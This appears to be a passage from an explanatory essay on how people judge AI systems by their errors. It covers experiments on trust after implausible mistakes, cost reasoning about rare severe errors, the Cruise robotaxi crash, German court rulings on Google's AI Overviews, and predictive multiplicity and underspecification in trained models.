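Dreyfuss and Raux used problems from the same collection to test the prediction about all-or-nothing choices. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI system and saw whether their choice solved each one. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. At the end, participants decided who would do ten more problems of each type. The best choice was to give the easy problems to a person and the hard ones to the AI.

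Fifty-nine participants saw an AI named Morgan, which had a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 saw a "black box" with no human features. Of Morgan's users, 34 per cent gave it both types of problem, compared with 15 per cent of black-box users. Only 55 per cent of Morgan's users made the best choice, compared with 73 per cent of black-box users.

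These figures come from a second round of the experiment. In the first round, with 309 people, the black box also made participants less likely to hand over everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many had misjudged which problems people find hard, so in the second round they told participants which problems came from grade school and which from high school. The black box also lowered participants' initial expectations of the AI. The difference in full adoption remained significant after controlling for these expectations, but the black box may have changed more than projection.

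Vafa and colleagues found a related problem with stronger language models. Using predictions of what people would believe about each model, they scored eight models on how well people could tell which questions each would get right. GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, scored highest when unjustified confidence and unjustified doubt counted equally. The researchers then gave much more weight to unjustified confidence, to represent a user who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure of its answer. GPT-4 now scored lowest, at 0.379, though the best score was only 0.392, for the much weaker Alpaca. With this weighting, the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong, so people would have given GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of correctly answering questions it went on to fail.

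All eight models are now obsolete, and the ranking at the 99 per cent threshold depends on tiny differences between predicted beliefs, but the mechanism is still plausible. When a model gives many impressive answers, people expect it to succeed on questions they see as similar. In one example, Llama-2, an older model from Meta, correctly worked out one player's position in a puzzle about a football team. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

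### Mistakes that make no sense to people

People judge an AI system's mistake by how easy the task would be for a person, and also by whether a sensible person could have made the same mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux studied the second standard with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the user's and shows its answer, which people have already checked. When the match is wrong, the user gets good advice on a different question.

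Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misheard the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. The researchers selected five pairs of conversations from about 2,200 real ones. In each pair, users had asked the same question in different words and received useless answers. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as about equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to make one of the mistakes than the other.

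The experiment involved 905 people who were parents of young children, expecting a child or trying to have one. Each saw three useful answers from Dewey, then two useless ones that were either both reasonable or both unreasonable. The useless answers lowered trust in both groups, but the drop was 75 per cent larger among people who saw the unreasonable ones, and the drop in their estimates of Dewey's accuracy was 80 per cent larger. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49 per cent chose Dewey, compared with 39 per cent of those who had seen unreasonable ones.

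Dreyfuss and Raux also tracked who used the chatbot over the next three weeks. The shares were 3.3 and 1.3 per cent, or only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is the stronger evidence.

Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so the difference in trust cannot reflect a difference in its accuracy, but that does not make it foolish. Someone who gets advice about installing a car seat may reasonably hope that Dewey will understand a clearer question, whereas advice about baby food doesn't show what went wrong. Participants also did not know that Dewey could only pick from prepared answers. A human adviser who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would have serious problems, but Dewey had matched the question to the wrong prepared answer, and users rated most of its answers as highly useful.

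Some people who know how machine learning works also prefer plausible mistakes. For *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) interviewed ten students who had taken a machine learning course and five engineers who worked in the field, just after they had reviewed the output of three image-recognition systems with accuracies of 51, 65 and 83 per cent. Five of the 15 said they thought better of a system when its mistakes made sense to them, such as mistaking a cat for a dog rather than for an airplane. One engineer said the first error he noticed "destroyed my trust. And after that, I could not trust it".

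The interviews included too few people to show how common these reactions are, but they do show how easily people can mistake implausibility for severity. One participant called confusing a cat with a dog the less severe error, although neither mistake would have harmed anyone. In the triage example, the error is both implausible and harmful, because no doctor would miss that heart attack and missing it could kill the patient. A subtler heart attack that many doctors would miss could be just as deadly, but the nurse would probably blame the model less for missing it.

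Heuer and Breiter suggest that developers could design the kinds of errors a system makes, since plausible errors might increase trust. They leave open whether a system that fails in plausible ways is preferable. If its accuracy stays the same, people would trust it more without better reason and might find its errors harder to spot.

### An experiment without the expected effect

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) challenge these findings most directly in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price,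 they paid that price, so it made sense to bid what the chance was worth to them.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones. This difference was not significant (p = 0.161), although Anthis and colleagues had predicted that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more.

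The result does not rule out a small effect. The estimated difference was about 1 cent with a standard error of about 1 cent, so the true difference could be as large as 3 cents, which is as much as two additional errors lowered bids. Bids also responded only weakly to performance. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid 45 cents for a tool with a 90 per cent chance of success and 25 cents for one with a 50 per cent chance, but the actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

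Easy errors did have a significantly worse effect than hard ones on participants' answers to survey questions about AI in general, such as whether it made them more productive (p = 0.036). Perhaps seeing AI fail at something simple lowered their opinion of AI without changing what they would pay for this tool. Anthis and colleagues also found a clear effect on bids among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After seeing five errors, these participants bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams. People who follow the subject may already know that AI can fail at simple things. However, this was an exploratory subgroup analysis and would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

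The two experiments also differed in how many results participants saw. In the updating test by Dreyfuss and Raux, people saw one. Those who watched the diagram tool saw ten, so anyone who saw it fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones. To see how much this could matter, suppose an observer who projects fully sees five easy tasks and five hard ones, with one failure among the ten. Given the failure rates in the table, the observer should think it over 99 per cent likely that the agent is able if the failure was on a hard task, and still 98 per cent likely if it was on an easy one, because the five successes on hard tasks outweigh that failure.

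With five errors, though, the same calculation gives an agent that failed all the hard tasks a 53 per cent chance of being able, and one that failed all the easy tasks about 0.01 per cent. Yet the gap in bids between easy and hard errors was only 2 cents after one error and 1 cent after several. Hardly any person, able or weak, would fail every simple diagram and draw every complex one, so participants who saw this may have stopped judging the tool by human standards. The diagrams may also have been too alike for anyone to find the errors strange. The simplest had three boxes and the most complex seven, whereas the easy and hard mathematics problems were very different for people.

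Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two properties of a jagged frontier. The frontier is aligned if the tool succeeds and fails where a user would expect, and it is clear if the user can tell where that happens. Alignment makes clarity easier, because users need fewer examples to learn a pattern they already expect, but a frontier can be clear without being aligned. In this experiment, participants could see fairly easily whether the tool failed on simple diagrams or on complex ones. If people mainly want to know when they can depend on a tool, they should accept both patterns about equally.

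This account could also explain why many people who used Morgan still chose badly after 60 problems. Morgan solved 66 per cent of the easy problems and people solved 78 per cent, a gap that is hard to notice when successes and failures come in random order. Anthis and colleagues propose testing the idea by making errors random or linking them to details that users are unlikely to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect an unclear pattern to reduce reliance more than a clear but surprising one.

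The nurse cannot tell from one missed heart attack whether the model fails on heart attacks in general, on some odd combination of details in this man's record, or almost at random. She may therefore have little to judge it by except what the same mistake would mean if a doctor made it. The diagram experiment did not test how people respond to an error this rare, since even its most reliable tool failed once in ten attempts.

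## When it is reasonable to judge a system by its worst error

When one error can do thousands of times as much harm as another, it may be sensible to give more weight to the worst case than to the average. Psychologists usually treat algorithm aversion as a mistake, because people in their experiments gave up a forecaster that would have earned them more money, but a single error in those experiments could cost participants no more than part of a small bonus.

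### Adding up the costs

Suppose a company tries two models on 10,000 decisions each. Model A makes 200 errors that cost $100 each. Model B makes only 50 such errors, but it also makes one that costs $1,000,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors costing $100 | 200 | 50 |
| Errors costing $1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 98.00% | 99.49% |
| Total cost | $20,000 | $1,005,000 |
| Cost per decision | $2.00 | $100.50 |

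Model B is more accurate, but its errors cost about fifty times as much, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would pick the wrong model. One severe error accounts for 99.5 per cent of B's total cost, and a buyer who looked only at that error would estimate the total almost exactly.

In general, if ordinary errors have probability $p_o$ and cost $c_o$, and severe errors have probability $p_s$ and cost $c_s$, the expected cost per decision is

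$$C = p_o c_o + p_s c_s$$

The severe error matters more than all the ordinary ones together when $p_s c_s$ is larger than $p_o c_o$, so even a very costly error can matter less if it is rare enough. Model B avoids 150 of A's ordinary errors in every 10,000 decisions, which saves $1.50 per decision. Those savings cover a million-dollar error about every 667,000 decisions. If the severe error is rarer than that, B costs less than A, and a company that rejects B because of one disaster will pay more for errors in the long run.

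The company has seen the error only once, which is a tiny sample. But if the true rate were one in 667,000, the chance of seeing the error in 10,000 decisions would be only about 1.5 per cent. The company therefore has good reason to suspect that the error is more common and that B is expensive.

The company has much less reason to think that A is better. If A also made a million-dollar error once in 10,000 decisions on average, it would still have a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one. And if the two models were equally prone to such errors, a single error would have been as likely to come from A as from B. By switching to A, the company would accept 150 more ordinary errors per 10,000 decisions for protection it may not be getting. It needs to know why B failed and whether A would fail on the same case.

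The calculation also assumes that somebody can absorb the loss. A company with $500,000 in the bank would not survive B's first severe error long enough for the savings to add up. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though the premiums exceed the average loss from fires. A patient who dies because of a triage error gains nothing from the model's good record with later patients. People who cannot absorb a severe error can reasonably avoid it even when it is too rare to dominate the average cost.

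### What one error reveals about untested cases

A severe error can also be evidence of how a model handles cases that its developers hardly tested. Suppose one patient in 1,000 at the hospital has an unusual combination of details in their record. A test on 10,000 patients would include only about ten of them, so the model's overall accuracy would barely depend on how well it handles their records.

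Now suppose the hospital's managers think there is a 99 per cent chance that the model makes a severe error on one in 10,000 of these patients, and a 1 per cent chance that a defect makes it fail on half of them. If it then fails on one patient, Bayes' rule changes the odds from 99 to 1 that the model is sound to about 50 to 1 that it is defective (99 × 0.0001 against 1 × 0.5).

One case is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but it can be enough to decide between two explanations if one of them makes the case almost impossible. The conclusion depends largely on which defect the managers suspect. If they suspected one that only doubled the error rate, the same failure would leave the odds at about 50 to 1 in favour of a sound model.

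In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people treat an accident as a signal about what may happen next. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology can have much larger consequences if people take it as a warning of worse to come. Slovic's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody at the time but led to tighter regulation and greater public opposition to nuclear power.

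Slovic's account explains why people react strongly to an accident that did little damage, and the calculation above shows when they are right to do so. Their reactions can still be out of proportion, because an accident that looks like a warning may be a coincidence, and people who know little about a technology have trouble telling the difference.

An error in software also has wider implications than the same error by a person, because every copy of a model has the same defects. If 1,000 doctors each overlook 1 per cent of medical conditions, but have different gaps in their knowledge, about ten of them will overlook any given condition. If 1,000 hospitals use the same triage model, and it overlooks 1 per cent of conditions, it will overlook any given condition at all of the hospitals or at none of them.

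The average number of missed cases is the same, but the hospitals with the model cannot protect patients by checking its results with another copy. If two doctors each miss a condition 1 per cent of the time and err independently, both will miss it once in 10,000 cases, whereas two copies of the triage model will miss the same cases. Chatbots are a partial exception because they generate text partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently.

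One advantage of shared defects is that developers can correct them everywhere at once. A doctor who learns from a missed heart attack improves only her own work and perhaps that of a few colleagues, whereas a software update can reach all 1,000 hospitals overnight. Compared with a doctor's error, a severe error by a model is therefore a stronger reason to stop using the model until developers fix it, but a weaker reason to give up on it for good.

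### Strange errors

Someone who knows that a machine is more reliable than a human expert may still have reason to trust it less in a particular case. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, imagine an oncologist who considers a patient eligible for chemotherapy and a medical AI that gives the opposite answer. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 earlier cases and the AI in 990. According to the philosophical theory of reliabilism, a belief is justified to the extent that a reliable process produced it. A reliabilist who knew only these two records would have to side with the AI.

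Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that the records show how many errors were made but not what kind. They borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger says whether photographs show cubes. Roger is nearly always right, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Anyone who heard this would wonder whether he had ever known what a cube was. People rarely have to think about such mistakes when they judge a human expert, because they already know roughly what mistakes a competent person makes. They don't have this knowledge about a machine learning model.

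Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it results from a change to the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the right answer would find the output radically wrong. For example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, but a model labeled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Strange errors can also occur without tampering. Researchers have assembled ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that cause image models to make radical errors.

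Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine a medical system that mistakes a brain tumour for meningitis because of an inscrutable pattern in a scan. The triage model's error, rating a heart attack as a minor complaint, is certainly radical. Whether the error is also strange in their sense depends on what caused it.

The argument is incomplete, because odd-looking mistakes do not change the overall accuracy of an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time. The missing step is that the AI is less reliable in cases where it disagrees with the oncologist, who is right 95 per cent of the time. If the two make errors independently, only the AI is right in 0.99 × 0.05, or 4.95 per cent, of cases, and only the oncologist is right in 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95 per cent. The AI is therefore right in about 84 per cent of their disagreements.

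Now suppose that, on cases specialists find easy, oncologists are wrong once in 1,000. If the AI's errors followed human difficulty, it would hardly ever fail on these cases either. But if its errors are strange, it may fail on them as often as on any others, once in 100. Only the AI is then right in about 0.1 per cent of easy cases, and only the oncologist in about 1 per cent, so when they disagree, the AI is right only about 9 per cent of the time.

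A person can therefore accept that the model has the better overall record and still be right to overrule it on an easy case. If the nurse followed its ranking for patients with vague symptoms but ignored it for the man with crushing chest pain, she would be making good use of both the model's record and her own knowledge. She would be wrong to conclude that its other rankings are worthless.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs concede that it is unclear whether a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question can be radical, so their own example, eligibility for chemotherapy, fits their argument poorly. The argument works better for a diagnosis with hundreds of possible answers. Their conclusion that nobody can accurately quantify how far an AI's output justifies a belief seems too strong. Doctors working with Wu and colleagues rated how harmful different pieces of medical advice would be, and a developer could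 publish such ratings alongside accuracy. But nobody can rate an error that has not yet appeared, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs are right that strange errors are especially hard to anticipate.

Humphreys suggested a stricter rule, which Rathkopf and Heinrichs adapt to medicine. Hospitals would use a model only if none of its outputs could be further from the truth than some limit $\delta$, with experts judging that distance. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that testers can never check every input, so they can only report that they have not yet seen an error beyond $\delta$. They also object that the rule would exclude some strange but accurate models in favour of others that make more mistakes.

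In the oncologist example, replacing the AI's judgements with the oncologist's would add 40 errors per 1,000 cases. If an ordinary error costs $100, those errors cost $4,000, and the switch is worthwhile only if the strange errors it prevents would have cost more than $4,000. Hospitals that rejected the AI simply because its mistakes were strange could harm more patients.

### Comparison with human error

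People who hear about a machine's severe error usually do not hear how often humans make the same one. In the study of children's triage, nurses matched the physicians' ratings only about half the time. Suppose the nurses at the hospital give a low priority to one in 5,000 obvious heart attacks, and the model to one in 10,000. If the managers switched off the model after a newspaper reported its error, twice as many obvious heart attacks would be given a low priority.

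Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers because police and insurers record human drivers' crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian. The researchers worked for Waymo, and the results apply only to its cars in the places where they operated.

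The figures are good evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths, the worst outcome. American roads had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. At that rate, 56.7 million miles of driving would produce about 0.7 deaths, so even no deaths over that distance would not show that the taxis kill fewer people. The average human driver is also the wrong comparison for some people, because drunk and exhausted drivers raise the human crash rate. A careful driver deciding whether to take a driverless taxi should want it to be safer than the average.

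If a system is safer, rejecting it also harms people. About 41,000 people died on American roads in 2023. Cars that halved the death rate and did a tenth of all driving would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. Banning them for a year after a horrifying crash would lead to about 2,000 more deaths. Nobody could identify the people who died because of the ban, whereas newspapers could print a photograph of the crash victim. These preventable deaths are the best argument against judging a system by its worst error, though the argument depends on good evidence that the system is safer overall.

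A system's benefits also depend on people being willing to use it. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, points out that a self-driving car could drive perfectly and still fail if people did not trust it enough to ride in it. Kaufman also found that the effect of a car's communication errors on riders' trust depended on the driving context. A company that wants its safer cars to save lives therefore has to care about errors that frighten people, even if those errors cause only a small part of the total harm.

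### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, lost its permits after one crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

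Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended when the taxi stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. In November 2024, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators that left out the dragging.

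The effect of the crash is hard to separate from the effect of what Cruise told officials. The human driver caused the first impact, and the taxi might not have been able to avoid the second. The dragging was the taxi's own severe error, and Cruise failed to disclose it properly. When officials learned about it, they had new reasons to distrust both the car and the company.

In August 2023, before the suspension, the department asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its taxis collided with a fire engine, but did not suspend its permits. The October crash was worse, so a stronger response might have followed even if Cruise had been open about it. But Waymo's taxis kept operating in San Francisco after the suspension, which suggests that regulators did not take the crash as evidence against driverless cars in general.

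One error can reveal a serious defect in software, as it did at Cruise. In November 2023, the company recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. American drivers are involved in about one death per 80 million miles, so this defect alone could have caused serious injuries about as often as human driving causes deaths, or several times more often. Regulators therefore had reason to take the defect seriously after one crash.

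General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, more than a year after the crash. It had spent over $10 billion on Cruise, and it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The crash probably contributed to the decision, because it took Cruise's driverless taxis off the road and let competitors get ahead. But the business was already extremely expensive, and nobody can say whether General Motors would have kept it going without the crash.

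### German courts and false search answers

Courts often have to judge a single output, regardless of how well the system performs on average. In May 2026 the Munich I Regional Court ruled on two false answers in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above ordinary search results (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned two related Munich publishers. In January, someone had searched for the name of their online shop together with the German word for a scam, a query suggested by Google's search box. The overview began with "yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices, that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, and that they often changed names. It also linked them to unrelated companies.

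The publishers complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar answer, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishers with one of the dubious companies.

Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites and that users could check the links. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company said its overviews were designed to reflect information already on the web. But LG München I found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The model had combined information about different businesses into a new claim. The court treated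 that claim as Google's own because Google offered the model and alone controlled how it worked.

The judges also rejected the argument that users know they should not blindly trust AI. They accepted that users could find the mistake by following the links, but ruled that Google was still responsible for the false statement. They added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every source. Google cannot easily promote the feature as a way to save time and also expect users to repeat the research.

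After the ruling, Google told Reuters that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). A study found that the overviews regularly contain incorrect information (mentioned in Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Both statements can be true because the feature answers so many questions. But the publishers had asked the court to stop particular false claims about them, not to decide how accurate the overviews are on average, and accurate answers to other questions did nothing to repair the publishers' reputation.

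The court's order is just as specific. Google must not repeat the listed claims about the publishers as they appeared in the two overviews, and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court did not require Google to withdraw the feature or prove that it was accurate in general. It also rejected some of the publishers' requests and made them pay a fifth of the court costs. The order is a temporary injunction, and Google said it would appeal.

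Under the German law that the court applied, the publishers did not have to show that Google was at fault or find out why the model had confused them with other companies. The Munich injunction only stops the false claims and awards no compensation, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs recommend forms of compensation that likewise do not depend on finding someone to blame, because developers often cannot foresee a strange error.

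A Hamburg court also ordered Google to remove a false claim that customers had sharply criticised a company. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), the court required Google to act once an affected person had shown concretely that a statement was false, but did not make it liable for every error by its AI. Google had ignored the company's complaint and could not produce convincing sources for the criticism. LG München I did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained.

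Judging a whole system by one error makes more sense when nobody can isolate the part that failed. Both courts acted on individual errors without having to decide whether the overviews were good or bad overall, because Google can keep one false sentence off the page and leave the rest of the feature running. The California regulator could not separate the error from the whole system so easily, because Cruise could not keep its taxis on the road and rule out another dragging until it had changed their software.

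### Whose trust changes

Users can remain loyal to a system that is in trouble with courts or regulators. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million in October 2025, although newspapers regularly reported on its mistakes. Publicity about severe errors therefore need not stop a product from growing. Some users may still have lost trust, since new users can outnumber those who leave, and people may keep using a chatbot they trust less.

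Most users never experience the severe errors they read about. They see mostly useful answers, and they may reasonably give their own experience more weight than a news report, although that experience is very weak evidence about rare errors.

Some people encounter a severe error without recognising it, so they keep trusting the system. Someone who read the false overview about the Munich publishers would have had no reason to trust Google less, and might have trusted the publishers less instead. The publishers, who stood to lose customers, knew immediately that the claims were false and so had reason to trust Google less.

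Even experts can overlook errors in their own field. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians who trusted a medical prediction system unconditionally in cases where its developers knew some of the predictions were wrong. It also describes physicians who relied on a tool for analysing colon images that its developers had tested on only three imaging machines. The physicians were probably unaware that the tool might work less well on other kinds of images.

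These few observations come from people who build such tools and do not show how common the problem is, but they suggest one reason people continue to rely on imperfect systems. Marai and colleagues argue that people use AI mainly because it does something they need and works reasonably well. They compare it to spam filters, which most people tolerate despite occasional failures and replace only when the failures become too annoying. That is a sensible way to judge a spam filter, because its mistakes usually do little harm and are easy to notice. A clinician who judges a medical system this way may learn about its worst error only after the error has harmed a patient.

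According to dpa-AFX's *Funke-Verlegerin Becker kritisiert Google wegen KI-Suche*, Germany's federal states want AI services to indicate how certain their answers to questions about news and politics are. One official called this a "probability index". It could help people decide which answers to check, but only if the system reports lower certainty when it is wrong, and the model that labeled a panda a gibbon reported 99 per cent.

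## How a trained model can err when nothing in the data or features looks wrong

A model can get a patient wrong even when his record and the training data look fine, and reading the data often won't reveal why. When the developers of the triage model check the record of the man with the heart attack, they find it complete, with his electrocardiogram included. The training data also contains plenty of heart attacks, all correctly labeled.

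### Training again with another seed

Training usually involves chance. Neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots and most image recognition, start with random parameters, and the training algorithm goes through the examples in random order. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the seed. Training twice with the same seed, data and code normally produces the same model. Changing only the seed usually produces a model that is about as accurate but gets some different cases wrong.

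Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity when several models perform almost equally well on a problem but disagree about individual cases. The models may differ in their seeds or in anything else. Marx and colleagues start from a baseline model $h_0$, normally the most accurate one. Its competitors are all models of the same type with an error rate at most $\epsilon$ higher, a set they write as $S_\epsilon$. They then measure multiplicity over $n$ cases in two ways:

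$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the two models disagree about case $x_i$ and 0 if they agree. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developers replaced the baseline with one competitor. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline. The disagreeing competitor can differ from case to case.

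The paper also proves that discrepancy can be at most $2R+\epsilon$, where $R$ is the baseline's error rate. The bound depends on errors because when two models disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the triage model only had to classify patients as urgent or not, and two versions of it each made 200 errors on 10,000 patients, an error rate of 2 per cent. They would disagree about 400 patients, or 4 per cent, if they had no errors in common, and about none if they made the same errors.

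Ambiguity has no such limit. Fifty models could each be 98 per cent accurate on the same 10,000 patients but make their 200 errors on different patients, so that every patient would get a wrong prediction from one of them.

Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity on eight sets of American criminal justice records. They used linear models, which add up points for details such as age and number of previous offences. For each person, they searched for the most accurate model that reversed the baseline's prediction for that person. If this model's error rate was within 1 percentage point of the baseline's, they counted the person towards ambiguity.

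One data set came from an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The best linear model made wrong predictions for 32.7 per cent of the people in it. A single competitor within the 1-point margin gave 17 per cent of people a different prediction from that model's, and 44 per cent could have received a different prediction from at least one competitor. This second measure, called ambiguity, ranged from 4 to 53 per cent across the eight data sets. In predictions of violent crime from the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 72.9 per cent for African-Americans and 37.2 per cent for white people.

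These models were far less accurate than the triage model, which left much more room for disagreement. The formula would have allowed a discrepancy of up to 66 per cent on the first COMPAS set. The results also come from a search for the worst case. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models with ordinary software and varied only a few settings, they found an ambiguity of 10 per cent instead of 44. Retraining a model a few times can therefore reveal multiplicity but not rule it out.

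Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) provide a more typical case in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. For each task, they fine-tuned the 2019 language model RoBERTa-large (trained it further on examples of that task) five times, changing only the seed. The paper reports the share of cases on which two runs agreed and the share on which both were right. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures.

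| Task | Average accuracy | Cases on which two runs disagreed | Share of one run's errors that another run repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 85.1% | 5.2% | 83% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.5% | 3.2% | 71% |
| MultiRC (checking possible answers about a text) | 79.0% | 23.8% | 43% |

The BoolQ and QNLI runs were almost equally accurate, but between a sixth and a third of one run's errors disappeared in another run. The MultiRC runs differed much more in accuracy, so part of their disagreement arose because some runs went badly. If the triage model behaved like the BoolQ runs, retraining it would correct about 35 of its 200 errors and introduce about 35 new ones, leaving its accuracy at 98 per cent. An investigator who compared the two versions would find the same patients, labels and code, with only the random seed changed.

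RoBERTa-large is tiny compared with current language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that comparisons across several seeds are rare because even fine-tuning a large model is expensive. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models by the probabilities they gave to each next token (a word or part of a word). Late in training, larger models with different seeds slowly became more alike again, but smaller ones never did.

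The models converged with one another less reliably on rare tokens than on common ones, and less reliably on content words than on words such as "the". If errors follow the same pattern, the errors of larger models should depend less on the seed overall but still vary with it on unusual names and technical terms. However, Fehlauer and colleagues measured only the distance between probabilities, and two models can differ in their probabilities and still give the same answer.

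### Underspecification

Models with the same accuracy can also rely on different information, and developers may not notice until conditions change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on withheld test data. Developers cannot distinguish these models by their test scores, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one they get.

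Suppose almost all the heart attack patients in the hospital's training data arrived by ambulance. A model that relied on arrival by ambulance would do about as well in testing as one that relied on the electrocardiogram, but it might miss a heart attack in a man who walked in.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet and varied only the random seed. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Two copies gave different answers on 16 per cent of the test images. Since they were almost equally accurate, each could be right where the other was wrong on at most 8 per cent of the test images. At least two thirds of the images that one copy misclassified were therefore misclassified by the other too.

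The researchers then tested the copies on damaged images. On heavily pixelated ones, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent, and the standard deviation across copies rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times its value on clean images. A copy's accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. A larger model was more accurate on clean images (86.2 per cent) and its copies disagreed less often (6.4 per cent), but they also varied much more on pixelated images than on clean ones.

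Another of their experiments, closer to hospital practice, used a model that predicts whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The model was trained on the records of 703,782 American patients, which include blood test results and the times the tests were taken. These times partly reflect hospital routine, because most patients have a certain blood test in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other times.

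D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model, using three types of network and five random seeds for each. All scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale where higher scores mean finding more rare events without raising too many false alarms. They then shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to kidney injury. The scores were now lower and further apart. Two versions that differed only in their seeds each changed many decisions, but mostly about different patients.

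In a preliminary test, a version trained without the times did just as well on the original records, so the times were not necessary for accuracy. The 15 versions had still learned to use them to different degrees. Nobody inspecting the records would have found a fault, because every recorded time was correct. The experiment does not show how many real patients the versions would have missed, because the researchers deliberately altered the records.

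Language models can also differ in this way. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models did about equally well, with scores that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But they differed widely in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

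### Rare cases and unusual combinations

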